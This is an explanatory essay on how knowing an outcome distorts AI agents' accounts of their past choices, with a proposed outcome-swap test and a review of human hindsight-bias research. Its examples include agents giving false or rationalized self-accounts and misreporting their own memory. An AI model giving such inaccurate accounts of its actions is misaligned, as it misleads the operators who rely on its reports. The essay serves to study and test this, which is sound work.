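# Hindsight in AI Systems' Explanations of Their Own Past Actions

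## What a model knows when it is asked why it acted

Hindsight contamination occurs when knowing the outcome of a past action changes the reasons given for it, and nothing the outcome reveals about those reasons justifies the change. This matters for AI systems because people tend to ask them to explain their actions after something has gone wrong. By then the system usually has access to the result. Its access to other information varies a good deal, depending on settings that the person asking may never have looked at.

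A language model takes in text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a continuation. It keeps no memory of a conversation between calls. As Waites explains in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself* (2026), the software around the model stores the history and sends it back with every call, as part of one long text. This text is the model's context, and the context window is the limit on its size, up to a million tokens for some of Anthropic's Claude models. The operator's standing instructions, the messages, the tool descriptions, the tool results and the answer the model is writing all count towards the limit.

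An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. The model writes a request to run a program, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text. Before acting, most current models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards the action. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

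### The two-tool example

Suppose an agent has to export a company's sales data every night and can use either of two tools, which cost the same. The log covers 200 past runs of each tool, with a success rate of 85% for tool A and 60% for tool B. The agent reads the log, notes in its reasoning trace that A has the better record, and calls A. The call times out by accident, not because of a new fault in A. In the morning, the operator asks the agent why it chose that tool.

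The set-up follows *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an experiment on the lessons that agents write for themselves after a run. In that experiment, the better tool had a recorded success rate of 80 to 93% and the worse one 50 to 70%, and Nakayashiki included a scenario only if the better tool would stay better after any single further result. This scenario meets the same condition. One more failure would lower A's success rate from 85% (170 out of 200) to 84.6% (170 out of 201), while one more success would raise B's only to 60.2%. An operator who uses the tool every night should expect four or five failures a month with A and twelve with B.

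### What happens when the question arrives

The operator's question starts a new call to the model. The software assembles a context from the stored history and adds the question at the end. The provider may then remove or shorten parts of this context. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each token depending on that context and on the tokens already written. It does not look up a stored reason at any step, so the answer is new text about the earlier action, though it may read like a recollection.

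If the software sends back exactly the same text as before, however, the model recomputes the same internal states over that text or loads them from a cache, so some trace of the original processing is available in principle. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this trace when they explain themselves.

When the agent chose, its context held the task, the log and its own notes. In the morning it also holds a timeout and a message from someone who may be annoyed. "Why did you choose A?" is fairly neutral, but "Why did you use a tool that doesn't work?" presupposes that the choice was at fault. The context may also lack the most relevant line, the agent's own comparison of the two records. The agent's answer then becomes part of the input to the next turn. If it wrongly concedes that it was careless, the concession will be in the transcript when it answers a follow-up question,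 and will look much like any other fact.

### Whether the earlier reasoning comes back

Providers differ on whether a model receives its reasoning from earlier turns, and the rules have changed recently. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 by default receive the inputs and outputs of each earlier step, but not the reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models by default receive whatever earlier reasoning is available. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the release of the GPT-5.6 family to July 9, 2026, and lists "persisted reasoning" among its new features. So on GPT-5.5 with default settings, the export agent would get the log, the call to A, the timeout and the operator's question, but not its own notes on why A was the better choice. On GPT-5.6 it would also get the notes, provided the operator's software links or resends the earlier responses.

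Anthropic's models divide in a similar way. According to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while Haiku models through Haiku 4.5 keep only the reasoning from the current turn. The version identifiers in AWS's *Extended thinking* date Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only a month apart, to October 1 and November 1, 2025.

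Anthropic defines a turn as the whole chain of tool calls and results up to the finished answer, so during the night even Haiku 4.5 has its earlier reasoning in context. When a user message arrives that is not a tool result, Anthropic strips all previous reasoning from the context, and the model continues as if that reasoning "were never there". On these models, asking the agent why it chose A therefore removes its earlier reasoning about the choice.

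DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires developers to send the model's reasoning back in all later turns if the model called a tool between two user messages. Otherwise, that reasoning is dropped from later turns. An export agent on DeepSeek that had called a tool would therefore still have its reasoning in the morning. Google's *Thought signatures* describes how developers return the reasoning of Gemini models in encrypted form.

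Ordinary events can override these defaults. OpenAI lets a model reuse earlier reasoning only within the same model family, so if an operator puts the question to a model from a newer family, that model doesn't receive the earlier reasoning. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 also drops it. On GPT-6.2 and later, rewriting an earlier tool result (to tidy up a log, for example) makes the interface discard the reasoning that came after it. Bugs can also remove reasoning. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic began clearing older reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every later turn, and Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" until a fix on April 10. An operator who returns in the morning to ask about an overnight failure is resuming this kind of idle session.

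The person asking can see little more of the reasoning than the model can. OpenAI and Anthropic show at most a summary of the raw reasoning. In Anthropic's case, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. An operator who compares the agent's explanation with the summary is therefore not checking it against the reasoning itself. Requests for several recent Claude models to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer may also be refused. This documentation establishes what information a model can have available when it answers, but does not measure how the loss of earlier reasoning affects its explanation.

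### What a summary leaves out

Long-running agents lose older turns and tool results as well as their reasoning. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software can compact it by replacing the older turns with a summary. Claude writes its own summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write a custom prompt for it when the default summary drops something needed later. OpenAI carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward in an encrypted item that people cannot read. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that developers can also set rules for clearing old tool results. If the export agent's reliability log were cleared this way, the agent would have to explain its choice between two tools without the figures that favoured one of them.

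A summary can also lose the difference between what the agent knew and what it only supposed. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (September 2026) measured how much a hypothesis that should have been given up still influenced a model's later work. Models working from a summary carried over more of the old hypothesis than models working from the raw history, and the paper suggests that summarizing can "compress away epistemic status". The experiment concerned stale guesses and did not ask models to explain past actions, so its relevance here is indirect. But a similar problem could arise if the software compacts the conversation after the timeout, because the writer of the summary already knows that A failed. The writer could easily put "Chose A, which proved unreliable", and the agent would read that the next morning as a plain record of what happened.

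Waites built a compaction system, set it to run after a single message, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said it had not. It confirmed that its context contained a summary, but said the system had supplied this as a briefing at the start of the conversation. That was wrong, and the agent repeated it when pressed. Waites then added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, and the same model answered the same prompts correctly. This was one informal trial, and the question was about the agent's own memory rather than a decision. Still, it shows that an agent can give a fluent, confident explanation when it lacks the relevant fact, and that recording that fact can be enough to correct it.

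### A sound answer and a contaminated one

Here is a sound reply to the operator's question:

"I chose A because the log showed 170 successes in 200 runs, against 120 in 200 for B, at the same cost. That left a 15% chance of failure, and last night's run was one of the failures. The timeout alone gives me no reason to choose differently tonight."

And here is a contaminated one:

"Choosing A was a mistake. I chose it out of habit and didn't compare the two tools properly. The log contained warning signs, and anyone could have predicted this."

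The contaminated reply sounds more humble, and an operator might well prefer it, but it is false because the agent did compare the two tools. The reply contains several distinct errors.

Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Saying "Anyone could have seen this coming" treats a 15% risk as close to a certainty. In the classic study, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), people who learned how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely and also changed their view of which facts about the case were relevant. The second effect is especially relevant here, because A's thirty recorded failures were a minor consideration at night but can look like the main thing in the log in the morning. However, Fischhoff's experiment tested how people judge events, not how they explain their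 own choices. Looking back can also be unbiased. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias-inducing passages in news, exempts retrospective analysis that acknowledges the uncertainty of the time, as the sound reply does when it mentions the 15%.

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result instead of by the information available when it was made. Nakayashiki credits the idea to Baron and Hershey's 1988 work. Saying "Choosing A was a mistake" is an example if the timeout is the only reason for saying so. An agent can make this error even when it gets the odds exactly right. For example, it might reason that the choice was bad because the run had a 15% chance of failure and then failed.

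Post-hoc rationalization is explaining a choice with plausible reasons that did not produce it, whether or not the outcome is known. Suppose the model chose tool A because it was listed first, not because of its record. The sound reply above would then be a rationalization, though a reader could not tell this from the wording, and it would be just as false if the export had succeeded. The reply is sound only if comparing the records produced the choice.

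Hindsight contamination concerns how an agent's stated reasons change once it knows the outcome. After the export timed out, the agent said, "I went with A out of habit". If it would have cited the two success rates had the export gone through, with the same log and notes, then the failure changed its stated reason, even though a chance timeout is no evidence about whether the agent read the log. This comparison could be developed into a formal test. A changed explanation would be justified if the error message had revealed that the vendor had withdrawn tool A the week before and that the agent had skipped the notice.

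Contamination can lead an agent to credit itself as well as blame itself. An agent that picked tool B carelessly and got lucky might later report that it had judged B the better fit for the job. Contamination can also make an explanation more accurate. In the earlier example, the agent took A because it came first in the list. After a success it cites the reliability figures, and after a failure it admits that it took the first tool it saw. The failure changed the account without justification, yet the changed account is true. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, is therefore separate from contamination and needs its own test.

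The literature does not always distinguish these notions. Bernstein et al. (2016) list outcome bias and "mental contamination" among the "many aliases" of hindsight bias. "Hindsight contamination" is a description, not an established term. *Split the Labor* (2026) uses the phrase in passing for a reader that credits an early source with a reason that became apparent only later. The paper offers this as one of three possible explanations for why a system with access to later evidence unexpectedly did slightly worse than one without it. The experiment could not distinguish among the three.

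Two related terms concern the testing of systems on past data. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) uses "hindsight leakage" for later information that enters a system's memory and distorts its score on a historical task. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses "temporal leakage" for knowledge from after a cut-off date that appears in a model's rationale for a forecast. In both cases the later information should not be there. An agent explaining last night's export, by contrast, may know and mention that the export failed, so long as the failure does not alter its account of why it chose the tool.

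## When an outcome may change an explanation, and how to test for distortion

Whether the timeout distorted the export agent's account depends on what a timeout could reveal about the agent's reasons. D is the decision-time record, which is everything the system stored before anyone knew the outcome, including the task, the reliability log, the reasoning trace and any forecast. A is the action, in this case the call to tool A, and O is the outcome, success or failure. E is the explanation, counting only the reasons it gives for the action, since a sound reply may also mention the timeout.

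### The independence norm

If chance settled the outcome after the action, and the record is complete, the reasons should not depend on the outcome:

I(E; O | D, A) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means "given". The expression measures how much someone who already had the record and the action could learn about the outcome from the agent's reasons alone. In full,

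I(E; O | D, A) = Σ p(d, a, o, e) · log₂ [ p(e | d, a, o) / p(e | d, a) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of record, action, outcome and reasons. The fraction compares how often the agent gives reasons e after outcome o with how often it gives them overall, for the same record and action. If the outcome makes no difference, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. Any dependence makes the sum positive.

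Suppose an operator could replay the morning many times, with success and failure equally common, and the agent cited habit in 2% of its answers after a success and 20% after a failure. The mutual information between the outcome and whether the agent cited habit would be about 0.07 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, which makes a tenfold difference look negligible. It would also be the same if the two percentages were swapped, so it doesn't show which outcome makes the agent cite habit more often. A tester should also report the two percentages, which are more informative.

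"Chance settled the outcome" means that, once the agent had called tool A, a timeout was equally likely whatever had led to the call. "Complete" means that the outcome adds no information about the choice. The explainer must also have D and A in its context. If the provider has removed the agent's earlier reasoning, the agent lacks the full record, and its explanation may reasonably depend partly on the outcome.

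### What a failure can reveal

Suppose an agent checks the reliability log with probability 0.9 and, if it does, uses the better tool. If it doesn't check, it picks one of the two tools at random. The tools' success rates are again 85% and 60%. Someone who doesn't know which tool the agent used hears that the run failed and wants to know whether the agent checked the log.

An agent that checked fails 15% of the time, and one that picked at random fails 27.5% of the time, the average of 15% and 40%. The agent checks and then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, and picks at random and then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.0275. The share of failures that follow a check is 0.135 / 0.1625, or about 0.83. The failure therefore lowers the probability that the agent checked from 0.90 to 0.83, and a success would have raised it to 0.91, so this explainer is right to let the outcome affect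 its account.

Now suppose the explainer also learns that the agent used the better tool. This raises the probability that the agent checked to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, because it rules out half of the random picks. The failure then doesn't change that probability, because the better tool fails 15% of the time whether or not the agent checked. The 0.15 multiplies both possibilities and cancels, as 0.85 does after a success. Any further shift after either outcome is distortion. An explainer that still becomes more doubtful after the failure is making an inference that would be right for someone who didn't know which tool the agent used.

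The cancellation holds only if chance settled the outcome. Suppose the log sometimes contains an outage notice, and agents that check the log postpone the run when they see one. As a result, tool A fails 10% of the time after a check and 15% after a random pick. A failure of tool A would then lower the probability that the agent checked the log from 0.95 to 0.92, and the explainer should say so.

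Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, made the same distinction for people who evaluate decisions. They separated Actor Information, which only the decision-maker had at the time, from Judge Information, which only the evaluator has, and Joint Information, which both have. An outcome can legitimately change an evaluator's beliefs about Actor Information. To isolate bias, they therefore gave their subjects everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, plus the outcome. They noted that the decision-maker and the evaluator may be the same person at different times. This is also true of an agent explaining its own action, but an agent without its reasoning trace may lack some of the Actor Information it had when it acted.

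An outcome can also inform later choices. In Baron and Hershey's example, you learn something about the proportion of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it. The timeout likewise lowers tool A's success rate very slightly. The agent may use the new rate tonight, but can't cite it as a reason for last night's choice.

Courts routinely work with incomplete records. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, proposes that an outcome is relevant to the extent that one party's story would be more likely to produce it than the other's. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The majority of a US appeals court held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it. Dissenting judges thought it was relevant to how the driver had moved and to whether the officer should be believed.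 Other witnesses disputed the officer's description, so the jury had no complete record. In the log example, Wittlin's comparison is between 15% and 27.5% when the tool is unknown, and between 15% and 15% when it is known.

### Is hindsight bias irrational?

The explainer in the log example has exact probabilities, but people and models rarely do. Philosophers disagree about whether, without them, it is a mistake to find an outcome more foreseeable after it has happened. Psychologists usually consider it a mistake. Roese and Vohs wrote in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that hindsight bias "thwarts sound appraisal" when people need to understand past events as those involved experienced them. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that this change in judgment is often perfectly rational.

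Part of the disagreement is over the definition. Let S be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available beforehand supported a hypothesis H. On Hedden's definition, someone shows hindsight bias if learning that H is true makes them more confident that S was high:

P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

where t is some threshold. An alternative version replaces this with a rise in the expected value of S. Both versions leave open whether the shift is an error. The more common definition, judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was, builds the error in. Hedden offers two independent arguments. One concerns evidence that the person looking back doesn't have:

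1. People who judge a past decision rarely have all the evidence that the decision-maker had.
2. Evidence is less likely to mislead than not.
3. So learning that H is true makes it more likely that the unseen evidence supported H.

A juror who reads a short file about a derailment doesn't know what a long-time railway employee had noticed on the track. The derailment is some evidence that there was something to notice. Hedden allows exceptions, such as a demon known to be planting misleading evidence. The argument has the same structure as the log example in which the tool is unknown, and it no longer applies once the explainer has the complete record.

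Hedden's other argument grants the explainer all of the evidence:

1. Even someone who has all the evidence should not be certain how strongly it supports H.
2. If they have misjudged it, the truth of H makes it more likely that they erred on the low side.
3. So learning that H is true should raise their estimate of the support.

Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. The analyst thinks two versions are equally likely to be right. One gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should be almost sure that 0.999 was the right answer all along, even though the original data have not changed.

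Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, defends a similar conclusion by treating a claim about what it was rational to expect as a testable hypothesis. If we suppose that it is rational to be confident of an event, we should be more confident of it ourselves, much as we would defer to an expert who reasons better than we do. A hypothesis that makes an event more likely gains support when the event happens, and Bronfman sees no special reason to exempt hypotheses about rationality. Good evidence sometimes misleads, so a surprising result may be bad luck, but Bronfman argues that it still counts as evidence. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, ten heads in a row count against its being fair, even though a fair coin can produce them. Bronfman allows for exceptions, including events that become less likely because it is rational to expect them. If it is rational to trust a life raft, for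 example, more passengers may climb aboard and make it less likely to reach the shore.

The premise about uncertainty is disputed. The objection is that an ideally rational person would know exactly what any body of evidence supports, because reasoning alone can settle that. Hedden replies that hindsight bias would then be no more embarrassing than failing to know every truth of logic, and would still be the right response for anyone short of the ideal. He also doubts that even an ideally rational person would always know what the evidence supports, using a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem, then learns that someone put a drug in her coffee that causes unnoticed logical errors in 99% of people. She should no longer be certain of the theorem, even if she happens to be immune. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order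 Evidence*, later argued that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think, a view that covers outcomes too.

These arguments barely apply to the export agent. The log shows 170 successes in 200 runs for one tool and 120 in 200 for the other, which leaves hardly any doubt about which has the better record. More importantly, Hedden and Bronfman defend revising a judgment of how strongly the evidence supported an outcome. An agent that says after a timeout that it never read the log is changing its account of what it did, and doubt about how to weigh the log's figures cannot justify that.

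### Remembering one's own opinion

In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) distinguishes judging other people from judging oneself. Using an outcome to judge what someone else knew can be rational if that person may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. Sanchirico considers it irrational to use an outcome to judge what you yourself would have thought without it. A model that explains its own action without access to its earlier reasoning falls between these cases. It is judging its own action, but it had information when it acted that it can't now recover, so its position resembles that of someone judging another person.

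Dorst, in *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* (2024), extends Hedden's defence to one's own past opinions. Let X be the probability that someone gave H at the time, and suppose they are now unsure what X was. If they trust their past judgment at all, they should think that X tended to be higher for things that were true. Learning H should then raise their estimate of X by

Cov(X, H) / P(H)

where Cov(X, H) is the covariance between their past opinion and the truth of H, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The shift is positive whenever the covariance is. Dorst concludes that only someone certain of their exact past opinion, or someone with no trust in it, should avoid the shift.

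The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. If past opinions were well calibrated, so that things given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time, the formula reduces to the variance of X divided by its mean. Someone torn between having thought 50% and 70% should move from 60% to just under 62%. Dorst illustrates a typical hindsight shift with a move from 60% to 70%. Assuming the same calibration, a shift that large would be warranted only for someone who couldn't remember whether they had thought roughly 36% or 84%. Dorst accepts that people may trust their past judgment too much. Similarly, Hughes argues in *Evidence and Bias* that even if Hedden's arguments are right, people may systematically overestimate how much evidence an outcome provides. Hedden concedes this and adds that a shift may come from a wish to protect one's self-esteem.

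A reader of Dorst's post objected that a forecaster who gave a number in 2022 and has to recall it today should repeat that number. Dorst replied that the shift leads to an overestimate only if the number accurately captured what the forecaster thought. But he also says that people who have clear evidence about the objective probabilities, and so know what they thought, should not shift. The export agent could see a 15% failure rate, and if it also stored a forecast, it can report that forecast.

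Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, defends the psychologists against Hedden. Gerken draws two principles from Hedden's insights and argues that researchers often recognise them and design their studies around them, so ample evidence for both biases remains. Baron and Hershey's decision to leave no Actor Information supports Gerken's case. Legal scholars were less careful. Sanchirico found only two references to the rational use of outcomes, both in footnotes, in a large literature applying hindsight bias to law.

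Hershey and Baron wrote in 1992 that research on judging by outcomes had not shown the practice to be a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P". The log example suggests that this objection is partly right. It would be a mistake to conclude from the failed run that the agent probably didn't check, since the probability of a check is still 0.83. But as long as the tool is unknown, the failure does make a check somewhat less likely.

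### False from the start, or changed by the outcome

An agent can satisfy the independence norm even if all its explanations are false. Suppose it always takes the first tool in the list and always says that it compared the success rates. Its explanation never changes, so the mutual information between explanation and outcome is zero. Comparing answers across outcomes is enough to detect a shift, but detecting this error requires knowing what produced the choice.

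Removing a shift can even do harm. Suppose the same agent admits to following the list order in 10% of its answers before it knows the outcome, 5% after a success and 40% after a failure. A tester who looked only at the shift might recommend hiding failures from the agent, which would make its explanations less accurate.

A failure can also legitimately improve an explanation by prompting the agent to reread its record. The agent might find a maintenance notice that it had overlooked. The notice was already in D, so the corrected explanation rests on good evidence. But the agent might never have reread the record after a success. As Baron and Hershey observe, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If the agent rereads the record only after failures, its explanations as a group will make carelessness look like a cause of failure, even if the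 successful runs were just as careless. Asking the agent to reread the record after every outcome removes this imbalance while keeping the correction.

### The outcome-swap test

An outcome-swap test holds the decision and its record fixed, varies only the reported outcome, and compares the explanations. For the export agent, the tester saves the conversation up to the call to tool A, including the reasoning trace, and makes copies. One copy continues with a successful export and another with a timeout. The tester then asks the same neutral question in each, "Why did you choose A?" The error message must not include diagnostic information, such as a notice that the vendor had withdrawn the tool.

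| Condition | What the agent learns | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The export finished | Comparison with failure |
| Failure | The call timed out | Comparison with success |
| No outcome | Nothing about how the run ended | Shows which outcome moved the account, and how far |
| Irrelevant outcome | An unrelated job succeeded or failed | Shows whether any good or bad news has the same effect |

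Every saved decision should appear with both outcomes, success and failure. Comparing real successes with real failures would mix different decisions, and careless choices fail more often. In the log example, random picks make up 10% of all runs but 17% of the failures. Each explanation should come from a fresh session started from the same saved record, so that earlier explanations can't influence it.

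Without a no-outcome condition, a difference between the accounts given after success and after failure could mean either that the agent became harsher on itself after a failure or that it became more flattering after a success. The condition also provides a baseline for distinguishing an account that was already false from one that changed. Some saved decisions should be bad ones, such as a careless choice of tool B, because an agent can take undeserved credit only when it has chosen badly and been lucky. Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons offers a model for most of these controls, since it used assigned outcomes, irrelevant items, swapped lessons and fresh sessions.

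The people or programs that classify the reasons should not see the outcome, so the tester has to remove any mention of it from the answers first. A model's answers also vary when nothing has changed, so each condition needs many repetitions. With 100 independent answers per outcome, the difference between rates of 2% and 20% would be clear. Reliably distinguishing 2% from 4% would take more than a thousand answers per outcome. Mutual information estimated from a small sample tends to be above zero even when there is no effect. Randomly shuffling the outcome labels and recalculating shows how large a value noise alone would produce.

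A positive test result shows that the outcome changed the agent's stated reasons. This counts as contamination only if the agent had the complete record and chance determined the outcome. A tester can meet both conditions by including the reasoning trace and assigning outcomes at random, but the agent may still treat a timeout as evidence that something was wrong with the tool. If failures are independent, telling the agent so removes this reason to change its explanation.

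### Swapping labels instead of outcomes

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied the same logic to language models that judge other systems' work. A judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its verdict. The texts, X, stayed fixed while the researchers varied a cue, C, that was no evidence of quality, such as a label stating whether a language model or an older program had written each summary. They call a judge cue-invariant if two conditions hold:

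Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here r is the ranking, e is the explanation, φ is some measurable property of the explanation, and the E outside the brackets means the average. If we replace the cue with the outcome, and the texts with the record and action, the condition on explanations becomes a weaker version of the independence norm. It is weaker because zero mutual information would guarantee that every property of the stated reasons has the same average after either outcome, while this test checks only the properties the researcher chose to measure.

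The study compared five versions of the prompt: no labels, true labels, reversed labels, a credible but uninformative badge, and reversed labels followed by the true ones. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Most tests used two paraphrases of the same content, so that neither summary was better.

When Tapwal and colleagues replaced the reversed labels with the true ones, judges that gave a verdict and a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases. Judges asked to assess criteria such as accuracy and fluency did little better, at 76 to 82%. The rate fell to between 5 and 22% when judges first wrote notes with quotations, which they could not edit afterwards, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Ties may explain part of this improvement. Without labels, judges using locked notes declared a tie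 in 82 to 94% of comparisons, while those that gave only a verdict and a brief explanation almost never did. A tie was the right answer for equivalent summaries, and a judge that has declared one has little reason to change it after seeing labels.

The explanations are more relevant to hindsight contamination, especially those where the verdict stayed the same with and without labels. The researchers report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, the explanations would be nearly opposite in meaning, which is odd for two comments on the same texts. By comparison, padding one summary with redundant text moved the plain judges' explanations by only 0.14 to 0.18. The share of explanations whose language matched the label is easier to interpret. It was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25 to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B,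 and at most 10% for the other three models. The uninformative badge had a similar effect on the two more susceptible models.

The paper reports no confidence intervals and no repeated runs with different random seeds. It describes cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. Its judges usually saw the label before they reached a verdict, so the label could have influenced the verdict as well as the explanation. An outcome comes after the action, so it can influence only the explanation. The closest match to that situation is the condition in which judges received the true labels after a first verdict, but the researchers measured whether the verdict changed, not whether the judge gave new reasons for the old one.

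## How outcomes distort people's accounts of past decisions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how outcomes affect judgment by giving different people the same case with different endings, much as the outcome-swap test would do with an agent. Participants usually judged how likely an event had been, or how good someone else's decision was. In other experiments, people explained their own choices, but researchers seldom told them the outcomes. Hindsight contamination involves both explaining one's own choice and knowing its outcome, so the human evidence on it is plentiful but indirect.

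### Judging how likely an event was

Roese and Vohs describe two ways to measure hindsight bias. In the memory design, people estimate the probability of an event beforehand and try to recall that estimate after learning what happened. The bias is the gap between the two numbers. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome and answers as if it didn't know, while another group never learns it. The bias is the gap between the two groups' answers. Asking the export agent to recall a forecast it made before the timeout would follow the memory design. If it made no forecast, asking what failure rate it would have expected that night would follow the hypothetical design.

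Fischhoff gave students descriptions of about 150 words. One concerned the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on mountain ground that suited their raids, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. One group read only this. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that gave an ending, a different one for each group, so three of the four read a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings from the information in the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students:

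| Ending | Group told no ending | Group told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Four events and six versions of the experiment gave 24 such comparisons. In all of them, people gave the reported ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds they gave it roughly doubled. The relative increase was largest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

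The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact had been to the result. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Among Hebrew-speaking students, its rating was 5.78 for those told that the British had won, 4.11 for those told that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those told no outcome. This result comes closest to a contaminated explanation, because students saw the same fact as a major or minor cause depending on the ending they were given.

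Fischhoff gave another eighty students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The instruction barely helped. They still gave the reported ending a higher probability than uninformed students did in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average. The ending they were supposed to ignore also affected their relevance ratings. Either they didn't notice its influence or they couldn't undo it. The Gurkha case, which writers often use to illustrate the bias, hardly showed it in this experiment. Students told to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had read no ending. Fischhoff could see no explanation except sampling error.

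In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending. Most also gave reasons, and those who knew an ending gave more than those who didn't. Fischhoff found no workable way to analyse the content of the reasons, but he suggested that knowing the ending may help people decide "what to accept as reasons". A tester could easily count an agent's reasons in the same way.

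Replications of the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021. They repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The atlas also lists a failed 2024 replication by Pinto, which may be an earlier account of the Brazilian study, since both also examined depressive symptoms.

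Research leaves little doubt that hindsight bias exists, but its average size is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. At that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, at a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. Both analyses found larger effects with almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than with other material. These averages are therefore a poor guide to how much a failed export would change anyone's account of the decision.

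### Misremembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) used the memory design in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible results of a trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

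About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. Forgetting seems to have made this worse, since the figure was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they thought had not happened, with 57% tending to remember a lower probability than they had given. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers. On those lines, students who had given an event a 30% chance remembered giving it about 65% if they believed it had happened, and 26% if they believed it hadn't.

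Dorst argued that someone who is unsure of a past opinion should shift their estimate of it towards what happened. These results suggest that people shift too far. If the students had trusted their past judgment exactly as much as it deserved, the forecasts they reconstructed for events that happened would have been right on average. Instead, they were too high. The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They believed that one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, yet they remembered giving a low probability to hardly any of the events that happened.

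Some students who had made no forecast reconstructed what they would have said, and they showed much the same bias as those who had made one. Fischhoff and Beyth therefore saw little evidence that stating a forecast protects people from misremembering it, so a recorded forecast helps only if someone looks it up.

People also misremember how confident they were in themselves. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled the confidence they had reported before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they did (d = 0.36). This is closer than a forecast about Nixon to an agent's account of itself, because the outcome was the participants' own performance. However, they recalled only their confidence and did not explain any choice.

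People can misremember what they predicted without feeling that the event was predictable. Roese and Vohs distinguish the memory error ("I said it would happen") from believing that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen") and from believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, the expectations that people recalled moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, while their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and of inevitability by 8.5. So an agent that misstates its old forecast might still describe the timeout as a surprise, and asking the agent only whether the failure was predictable would not reveal the error.

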